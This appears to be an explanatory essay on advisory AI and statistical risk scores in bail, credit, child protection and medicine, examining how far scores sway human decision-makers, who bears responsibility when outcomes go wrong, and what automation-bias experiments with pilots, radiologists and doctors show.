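# AI scores that only advise: whether they shape outcomes, and who is responsible

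## What a score is and how it can affect a decision that someone else makes

A score is a number, rank or band that a computer system assigns to a person, usually to estimate how likely a future event is, such as a borrower defaulting or someone released after an arrest missing a court date. Banks, courts, child-protection agencies, employers and health insurers use scores to choose between people. In many of these settings a person still makes the final decision, and the organisations that sell scoring systems (vendors) or use them on people (deployers) often argue that they are not responsible for the outcome because the system only advises and does not decide. The strength of that argument depends partly on whether people decide differently when they have a score.

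The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output, any of which can influence the world outside the machine. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the definition clause by clause. Everyday use of the term "AI" is broader. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk instruments in criminal justice, reports that most of them rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning, and that some amount to a checklist of points.

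### From past cases to a probability

Developers build a score from records of people whose outcomes they already know. Some scores are made for pretrial hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers fit a statistical model to records of past hearings and of who later missed court or committed a new offence, then use the model to classify new arrestees. One widely used American instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), was built from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by APPR, the organisation that supports the tool's users. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, charge and record to produce separate scores for the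 likelihood of missing court, being arrested again and being arrested for a violent offence.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces Kentucky's 2011 checklist in full. It has twelve questions and a maximum score of 24 points. A pending case adds 7 points, and a past failure to appear, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse add 2 each. A man with all four has 13 points, which the state classed as moderate risk. If he also cannot verify a means of support, he gets a 14th point, which makes him high risk.

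A probability of this kind describes a group. If a score of 20% is accurate, about 20 of every 100 people with the same recorded facts will miss court or be arrested, but nobody can tell from the score which 20. The tools also don't rank people especially well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC lay between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who had the predicted event above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The records also have gaps. They contain arrests, which depend on policing as much as on crime, and they don't show what the people whom judges kept in jail would have done if released.

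A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a score does not estimate what the intervention would achieve. Even a perfectly accurate score would therefore not settle the decision. Among defendants with the same high score, cash bail might prevent some from committing a new offence, make no difference to others and make matters worse for a few. A judge who treats the score as a reason to demand bail is assuming that bail works on this defendant.

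### Who chooses the cut-off and the recommendation

To act on a probability, someone also has to pick a cut-off, the value at which the score triggers a label, a recommendation or a different procedure. The textbook method weighs two mistakes. Let *a* be how bad it is to act against a person who would have done no harm, and *b* how bad it is to leave alone a person who then does harm. Acting is better when the probability is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the second mistake is four times as bad as the first, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%; if they are equally bad, it is 50%. The method therefore recommends acting against a person with a score of 35% in the first case but not in the second. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses the term *threshold rule* for estimating the risk and then applying one cut-off to everybody.

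In practice, users often set cut-offs less rigorously. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes users setting some cut-offs to catch a required share of true cases and others to match the available capacity. A cut-off based on capacity changes when the budget changes, even if nobody's risk has changed.

The people who choose the cut-off are often not the people who built the score. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) gives an example from American breast-cancer prevention. The National Cancer Institute supplies a tool that estimates a woman's risk, but it was a guideline of the American Society of Clinical Oncology that told doctors to consider a preventive drug when the five-year risk exceeded 1.66%. Similarly, APPR insists that the PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention. Local officials write a matrix that matches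 scores to conditions of release, so two counties can give different advice about defendants with identical scores.

In Kentucky the state's pretrial agency built the checklist and sorted total scores into low (0–5), moderate (6–13) and high (14–24) risk. In June 2011 the legislature recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate bands, but judges had until then granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, an economist's study of the change, calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. The legislature left the scoring unchanged and added its own view of how many defendants should be released without money bail.

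A recommendation is a proposed action that someone has derived from a score and that the person deciding may accept or reject. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. Overriding was easy in Kentucky, where the judge spoke to a pretrial officer by telephone and needed only to give a reason, such as "flight risk". But by the time the judge heard the word "moderate", an agency had chosen the questions and the points, and legislators had decided where the advice to be lenient should stop.

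### How a score matters while a person still decides

A score can set the starting point for the official's own judgment. People who see a number before estimating something tend to give an estimate close to that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments that found it in professional judges. Albright summarises a field study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which examined sentencing recommendations that were too high or too low because of calculation errors and found that the errors affected the sentences. When a score influences someone despite good evidence that the machine is wrong, researchers call this automation bias.

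Other scores have their effect earlier, by determining which files an official reads first, or reads at all. The American system for allocating housing to homeless people uses risk assessments to help rank applicants by need, then offers available housing in that order. Even if a caseworker carefully judges every file that reaches her, no one considers the applicants too far down the list, so there is no human decision to compare with the score.

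Crossing a cut-off can also change the procedure without fixing the result. Under the cancer guideline, a doctor should consider the drug for a woman whose risk is 1.7%, but need not prescribe it. The instruction to consider it does not apply at 1.6%. In Kentucky, a judge who wanted money bail had to state a reason if the defendant had 13 points, but not if the defendant had 14.

That small duty is one example of how a decision-maker can be worse off for departing from a recommendation. An override may also trigger an audit, or look very bad afterwards if the defendant offends. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for errors made by going against the advice. The earlier judge detains above a risk of 20% because she considers a harmful release four times as bad as a needless detention. Suppose that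 a harmful release *against a recommendation to detain* is worse for her by another 5 units, on a scale where a needless detention counts as 1. When the system recommends detention, her cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. She then detains a defendant whose risk she puts at 15%, although with the same estimate she would have released the defendant had there been no recommendation.

Kentucky offers a test of this idea because judges already knew the risk bands in about 80% of cases before the law added its recommendation. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. (The 50% in McKay's account is an upper bound, because the law also required judges to consider the risk band.) Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can blame the legislature if things go wrong. The data fit this explanation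 but do not prove it. Because the recommendation was written into a statute, some of its effect may have come from the legislature's authority, which a vendor's software does not have. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after. This also hints that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame.

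Effects as large as Kentucky's may be unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

### Agreement and influence

An advisory system's agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. It is the easiest figure to collect about the system, but it is a poor guide to influence, which is the difference in outcome for the same case when the decision-maker sees the score, a different score or no score. Suppose a system recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applications, and an official decides all of them.

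| | Refusals among the 300 | Refusals among the other 700 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official without the score | 280 | 20 | 96% |
| Official shown the score | 295 | 10 | 98.5% |

In the first row, the official never saw the score, so it changed nothing, yet the official's decisions match its recommendations in 96% of cases (280 refusals and 680 approvals) because both are based on the same files. In the second row, the official refuses 15 more of the 300 people recommended for refusal and 10 fewer of the 700 recommended for approval. At least 25 outcomes have therefore changed, or 2.5% of the total, and the number is higher if any decisions moved away from the recommendation. Total refusals rise only from 300 to 305, so a manager who tracked only that figure would miss most of the effect.

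A second hypothetical official would refuse 150 of the 300 and 150 of the 700 without the score. Shown the score, she too refuses 295 and 10. Her agreement rate is also 98.5%, but the score has changed 285 outcomes. The deployer's records would look the same for both officials, because the officials differ only in what each would have done without the score, and a log of assisted decisions doesn't contain that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on human reliance on AI, makes the same criticism of studies that count only agreement.

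Some laboratory studies find the missing figure by asking for a provisional answer before they reveal the advice. They can then report the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. For the first official, it would be 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. However, an official who has already given an answer may treat the advice differently from one who sees it from the start. For part of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead compares people who saw the advice with a control group who judged the same cases without it.

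Outside the laboratory, an official usually decides each case only once, either with the score or without it, so researchers have to compare groups of similar cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court clerk's office gave the judge the PSA when the case number was even and withheld it when the number was odd. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing the PSA. About 25% of defendants in each group got cash bail, so here too the overall total hid some changes in who got it. Low agreement can also mislead, by making a score's influence look smaller than it is. In the Utah trial that Imai, Shin and colleagues analyse, judges who saw the PSA still demanded cash bail against its recommendation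 in 46.1% of cases, but they released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail, compared with 18.3% when they did not see it.

Comparing the years before and after a system is introduced gives weaker evidence, because other things change too. The Kentucky law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright had to remove those cases before she could measure the recommendation's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a randomised trial can underestimate the effect if the same judge handles cases with and without scores, because how she handles one case can depend on how many of her other cases come with a score.

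The first question about any score that officially only advises is how far it changed outcomes, although few deployers run trials and for many systems the evidence of influence is indirect or missing. The second is whom courts, regulators or the public held responsible when an outcome was wrong, since the vendor, the deployer, whoever set the cut-off and whoever signed the decision may all blame one another. The third is whether any of them could explain the score to the person it described. Even a simple formula does not guarantee this. Kentucky's checklist would fit on a page, but its judges heard only the band, so they could not have told a "moderate" defendant whether he had 6 points or 13.

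## The argument that an adviser is not responsible for the decision

Organisations that sell or use scores often answer a complaint about an outcome by pointing to the person who made the final decision. Green (2021), in a survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, quotes versions of this reply from organisations including Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk tool for American courts; Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA; and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose child-protection staff use a score. In Austria, officials described an algorithm for job-seekers as a second opinion. The German credit agency SCHUFA and the American software company Workday have argued much the same in court, with SCHUFA pointing to lenders and Workday to employers.

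Stated in full, this advisory argument has four premises:

1. The system outputs information, such as a number, a rank or a proposed action.
2. A person with the authority to decide makes the decision.
3. That person could have decided otherwise.
4. Responsibility for a decision lies with whoever makes it.

If all four are true, the organisation that supplied the score, or showed it to the decision-maker, is not responsible for the outcome.

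The argument draws on a common belief that people are generally not responsible for what others freely choose to do. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing, even though the attacker could not have used that knife without the sale, because the attacker's own choice comes between the sale and the injury. Lawyers in English-speaking countries call such a choice a new intervening act, and the traditional formula requires it to be free, deliberate and informed. A judge who reads a score, thinks about the case and demands bail seems to have made such a choice.

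Suppliers also can't control what their customers do. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility normally passes from a device's maker to its user, because the user learns from the operating manual how the device will behave and so can control it. If a candle burns a house down in ordinary use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. By this test, a vendor is responsible for scores that don't perform as specified, and the customer is responsible for the rest. Northpointe made clear that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. A Wisconsin judge still referred to its scores when he sentenced Eric Loomis, as Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*.

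Treating everything that influences a choice as a decision could also cause practical problems. Blood tests, exam results and house surveys would all count as decisions. A laboratory might have to hear patients' appeals about operations it never recommended. It would then have good reason to report less, or to add so many warnings to each result that doctors stopped reading them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

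The argument's conclusion is ambiguous because "responsible" has several meanings. Rubel and his co-authors explain some of them with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lives and property lost.

The drinking made a *causal contribution*, since nobody could explain the wreck without mentioning it. *Moral blame* requires more. If the captain drank because of severe clinical anxiety, the drinking still caused the wreck, but the captain may have lacked the self-control needed to deserve blame. *Legal liability* depends on the law, which here holds the employer liable even though the employer drank nothing. The *duty to give an account* is the duty to explain one's reasons to people who are entitled to ask for them. Rubel and colleagues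 regard this duty as the core of moral responsibility, but it differs from blame, because a vendor may owe people an explanation and, once it has given a good one, deserve no blame.

The advisory argument is often false if it means that advice does not affect the decision. Kentucky's judges were free to ignore the recommendation against money bail, but it still made them more lenient.

As a claim about liability, the argument is much weaker for deployers than for vendors. The free choice that supposedly interrupts a vendor's responsibility is made by someone else's employee, but when a bank or a county uses the argument, the choice was made by its own loan officer or caseworker, which puts it in the position of the shipowner. So even if every premise is true, the argument may only move liability from the vendor to the deployer.

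### Information that people are meant to rely on

Human advisers can be liable for decisions that other people make. Suppose a surveyor tells a couple that a house is sound without looking at the roof beams, which are rotten. The couple buy the house and then sue him. He can't defend himself by saying that he only supplied information and they chose to buy, because their claim is that they relied on what he told them when they made that choice.

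According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, a claimant alleging negligent misrepresentation must show that the adviser owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that the claimant relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Another firm, Lenczner Slaght (2024), specifies that the reliance must be reasonable. The buyer's free choice clears the knife seller of responsibility, but the surveyor is liable only if the couple made their choice in reliance on the survey. The difference is that the shop didn't offer the knife as guidance on what to do with it, whereas the couple paid the surveyor so that they wouldn't have to inspect the roof themselves.

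Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied these rules to a chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the decision, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's employees later said that the airline didn't allow this. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on its advice (Sookman 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*). It awarded $650.88 in damages (CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*).

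Air Canada's defence was nearly the reverse of the advisory argument. The airline claimed that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. But nobody seems to have argued the point in depth. Lenczner Slaght report that an employee represented the airline, and that apparently neither side offered evidence about who had designed the chatbot. A small-claims ruling based on so little argument is a weak precedent, though it is hard to see how even a better-prepared airline could have shown that part of its own website was a separate entity.

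Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, compares this defence, which an airline made to a tribunal, with Workday's position that its software only evaluates applicants and the employer chooses. She regards the two arguments as the same because each attributes the decision to something or someone other than the institution. This is a fair criticism of any organisation that blames the human reviewer in one case and the machine in the next. It doesn't refute a vendor that has always maintained that its customers decide, because that claim could be true regardless of what the airline argued.

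Scores also differ from the chatbot's answer in ways that make liability harder to prove. Moffatt could show that the chatbot was wrong from a single answer, because a statement about a fare rule is either right or wrong. A borrower can't show from his own case alone that a probability was misleading. He would need the results for many people with the same score, and only the lender or the vendor has those records. Moffatt himself also relied on the advice and lost money, but when a bank refuses a loan because of a score, the bank relies on the score and the applicant bears the loss. On Lerners' list, the bank might have a claim against the vendor for a careless score, while the applicant, who relied on nothing, would need a claim under some other law.

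### Whether the person could have decided otherwise

Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between suitable alternatives. He argues that the makers and operators of some machines do not meet these conditions. Suppose an adaptive lift system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The system has been changing its own settings to suit the traffic in the building, and its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine has caused harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly blamed.

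Matthias rejects the idea that a human expert could fill the gap by checking each output and taking responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If there were a pathologist to check it, he writes, nobody would need the program. Most scores are different because they were introduced where a judge or loan officer was already making the decisions. But Matthias also holds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, such as a car's navigation computer. A judge with a few minutes for a hearing is in a similar position with the PSA, which draws on far more cases than she will ever hear. She can reject the score, and she may know things about the defendant that it leaves out, but she can't easily tell when it is wrong.

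The responsibility gap is a weaker defence for the people who make scores. Matthias is writing about machines that change their own behaviour in use, which a checklist like Kentucky's does not do. For conventional programs, he holds the programmer responsible for every error. Even in the case of the lift, he accepts that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling it without properly warning of the dangers. Rubel and colleagues go further, arguing that a company that sells a robot toy without testing whether it might knock over a toddler has made an ordinary, blameworthy choice, however unpredictable the robot is afterwards.

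People with little control over a system can still get the blame for its failures. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks that the pipe where the accident began kept clogging, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

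Formal rules can have the same effect. Under American aviation rules, as Elish describes them, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane then crashes, the failure can only be the pilot's. A rule that a score is "only advisory" works in a similar way when an agency treats any error in the score as the official's failure to override it, without asking what the official could have noticed.

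Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and her main cases are emergencies. An official who reads a score usually has more time to think than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, but that time may still be short. In a 2025 newspaper comment on algorithms in general, which the Ford School quotes in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Green points out that human overseers often have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

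Green finds that people are mostly unable to make the corrections that laws requiring human oversight expect of them. He argues that these laws therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because an official's signature reassures the public without improving the score, and both the agency and the vendor can blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

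The reply is that human discretion does correct errors, and Green concedes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken scores. But staff can also override correct recommendations, so evidence that they catch mistakes doesn't by itself show that oversight works. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If staff reverse 40 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, the total number of errors falls to 80. If they reverse 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones, it rises to 120, which is worse than following every recommendation.

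Even the good result gives the agency only a partial defence, because 80 people still get a wrong decision and the agency chose both the system and the conditions under which its staff check it. Each of the 40 corrections also records a fault in the score. If the agency keeps these records but never looks at them, it can hardly claim later that it could not have known about the faults.

### Shared responsibility and hidden responsibility

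More than one party can be responsible for an outcome, which weakens the premise that responsibility lies with whoever decides. The captain's conviction, for example, does not reduce what the shipowner has to pay. Elish discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians who operated it largely escaped blame because, by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the causes to the manufacturer after months of work. It was still difficult to say who at the manufacturer was responsible, since many programmers and executives had contributed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands.

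A defender of the advisory argument can use this problem in its favour. If one judge is responsible for the decision, the defendant knows whom to appeal against, but if responsibility is shared, the vendor, the foundation that paid for the research, the officials who wrote the matrix and the judge may each send him on to the next. That is a good reason to have one person answer for the decision as a whole, but it doesn't excuse the others from questions about their own part in it. The judge could not answer most of those questions, because she didn't choose the training data and may never have seen the error rates.

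Some organisations go further and use a system to hide their part in a decision. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering and illustrate it with a story about a university. The head of a department wants to abolish an unpopular subject. She has the power to do it alone but doesn't want to face the subject's supporters, so she appoints a committee of people she knows are against it. When the supporters complain, she tells them that the committee decided. Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone launders agency when they are morally responsible in some area, give another person or process a causal role in it, present that person or process as, say, neutral or reliable, thereby obscure their own causal role, and as a result fail to account properly for what happens.

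Because of the last condition, the definition does not cover all delegation. If the head of department had appointed the same committee because she believed that departments should govern themselves, this would not have been laundering, even if she had foreseen the result. The paper similarly counts only the second of two practices at Uber as laundering. In the first, the company reminded drivers how close they were to their earnings goals, which may be manipulative, but it did so openly. In the second, it encouraged drivers to work at times when it predicted higher fares, although the extra drivers made higher fares less likely, and its co-founder said that the market, not Uber, set the price.

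In all these examples from companies, an organisation points to a process to avoid explaining its own choices. An organisation that uses the advisory argument points to a person instead, and the definition covers this too because a person can take over the causal role. An agency meets all five conditions if it gives a caseworker three minutes per file, knows that she will approve nearly everything, and describes her signature as an independent judgment.

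Officials can also hide behind scores, although Rubel and colleagues don't think this happened in the Loomis case. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it, and it required other judges to do the same. Rubel and colleagues would have called it laundering if the judge had merely written that he agreed with COMPAS. They admit that he may have confabulated, meaning that the score led him to the sentence and he came up with his reasons afterwards. We can't tell from his written reasons whether he did, so a judge can give the required reasons and still be wrong about how much the score influenced him.

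### What must be true for the argument to hold

The advisory argument is strongest when the person had a real chance to depart from the score. Beyond formal permission, an official needs time to read the file, the authority to reach another result and reasonable confidence that an honest override won't damage her career. Montgomery observes that a system's records show that somebody approved a recommendation, but not whether that person had a practical alternative.

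She also needs the information to use that chance, including what the score predicts, how often it is wrong, which people it is unreliable for, and which relevant facts it leaves out. The old formula about intervening acts already includes this condition, since it excuses the earlier party only if the later choice was informed as well as free.

The supplier must also not have invited her to rely on the score as she did. A warning in the contract matters, but so do the sales presentation, the training course and the design of the screen. A supplier that advertises shorter reviews encourages the buyer to check less.

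Suppose a vendor tells banks, clearly and in advance, that its credit score is unreliable for people with less than a year of borrowing history. A loan officer has an hour to decide, full authority to approve the loan, and a file showing that the applicant is 19 and has had a credit card for six months. She refuses him because of his score. The vendor can reasonably claim that it is neither to blame nor liable for this refusal, but the bank can't, because the loan officer was acting for the bank. The vendor's defence would be much weaker if it had also promised the bank that staff could decide each application in two minutes. In either case, if the applicant asks why six months of borrowing gave him a low score, the vendor can explain it to him, which the loan officer probably can't do.

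## Experiments in which people receive wrong advice

The argument that a score is only advice assumes that the person deciding can notice a bad score and reject it. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Most of these experiments look for automation bias, which can mean assuming nothing is wrong because an aid gives no warning, as well as following its wrong prompts. Psychologists first studied it in aviation.

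### A simulated flight with an unreliable aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of such studies, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

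Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and the gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events in the eight flights, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6.

The silent events could lead to omission errors, in which a person misses something because the aid didn't flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). (The report's discussion gives the aided group an accuracy of 65% on these events, but its average implies 59%.) The wrong instructions could lead to commission errors, in which a person obeys a prompt that other evidence contradicts. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions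 (65%), although the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student obeyed none of them, and 23% obeyed all six.

In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it, 88.7 against 83.7. The paper's abstract says that people without automation out-performed those with it, which is true of the events that the aid missed, and *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated that result as a warning about modern cockpits. On the 88 events that the aid announced properly, students with the aid gave 83 correct responses and the others gave 72. The aid therefore led to about eleven more correct responses on those events and about six fewer on the rest. If the students had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their total once it was wrong about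 one event in five.

A pilot who catches eleven more events and mishandles six others is better off on balance, at least if all the events matter equally. When each event is a different person's application for a loan or a benefit, the score helps some people and harms others. An agency can truthfully report that its decisions have improved on average even if the score led its staff to make errors they would not have made alone.

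The students followed the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. On average they estimated that it noticed 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Those who said that the aid let them shift responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people who answered a questionnaire afterwards, and some may have been making excuses for a poor performance. But it fits Albright's suggestion that Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation partly to avoid blame.

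### Telling people to check

A common response to automation bias is to tell staff to verify the system's output, or to have a second person review the case. Skitka tested both with another 144 students, who flew the same simulator alone or in pairs. She told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

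Neither the second crew member nor the word on the screen made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Crews ordered to check obeyed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for crews who could check but were not ordered to, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explaining the errors to crews reduced the figure to 2.59, but these crews still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many silent events as the others. With 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could have failed to detect a small benefit from the other measures, but probably not one large enough to make them a reliable safeguard.

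People may follow wrong advice because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and give it too little weight. An office rule requiring staff to open the file would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

The students were beginners, but Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested professionals in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI system. The system did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

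| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but in fewer than half of cases. The most experienced group had over 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. It had only five members, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

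These figures are an imperfect measure of the advice's influence. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have read the 12 images without one. If those images were difficult, some of the drop would have happened anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the numbers to clinical practice, because the system was simulated and so many of its suggestions were wrong.

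A pilot study from the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI tool, which the earlier experiment had not done. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers first judged a set of cases unaided. Six weeks later they judged them again with the tool, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

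The researchers also recorded where the readers were looking. For cancers that the tool had missed, readers' eyes settled on the image slightly less often than before (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Readers were therefore searching a little less thoroughly, but these differences are tiny compared with the fall of 32 percentage points. Some readers probably looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not flagged it.

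The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 cases where it wrongly marked something, readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% when they worked alone. On one normal mammogram the tool placed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the image fell from six to two. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. The Nottingham researchers suggest that makers of such tools should choose cut-offs that miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss a false alarm more easily than they can find a cancer the tool failed to mark. They also warn that too many marks slow readers down.

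If that is right, the vendor's choice of cut-off partly determines which mistakes the human reader will make, although the reader signs the report. The evidence is still thin, because the study had ten readers, they always worked unaided first, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a clinic.

### Doctors with a language model

A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, which might make a mistake more convincing than if it came as a bare number. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan that set out to measure how far doctors over-rely on ChatGPT-4o when they make a diagnosis. The doctors had training in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The trial's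 abstract, titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, says that the trial compared doctors whose AI advice contained errors with doctors whose AI advice did not.

According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the group given faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. If both groups had AI advice, the trial measured the effect of errors in that advice, not the effect of "AI exposure", which the newsletter blames for the loss. Doctors without AI might have done worse than either group. All of the doctors had been trained, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison and can't support the newsletter's implication that training is useless.

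*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made a right answer ten times as probable. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold, but both effects were evidently large. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a concern for risk scores, which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

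*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations that a language-model chatbot had helped to prepare with notes from consultations without its help. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than guessing, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

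That is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is much weaker evidence about what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, because the researchers had not planted any errors. If the chatbot mostly suggested what a competent doctor would have done anyway, the notes would look alike no matter how much the doctors trusted it.

### A score against a written assessment

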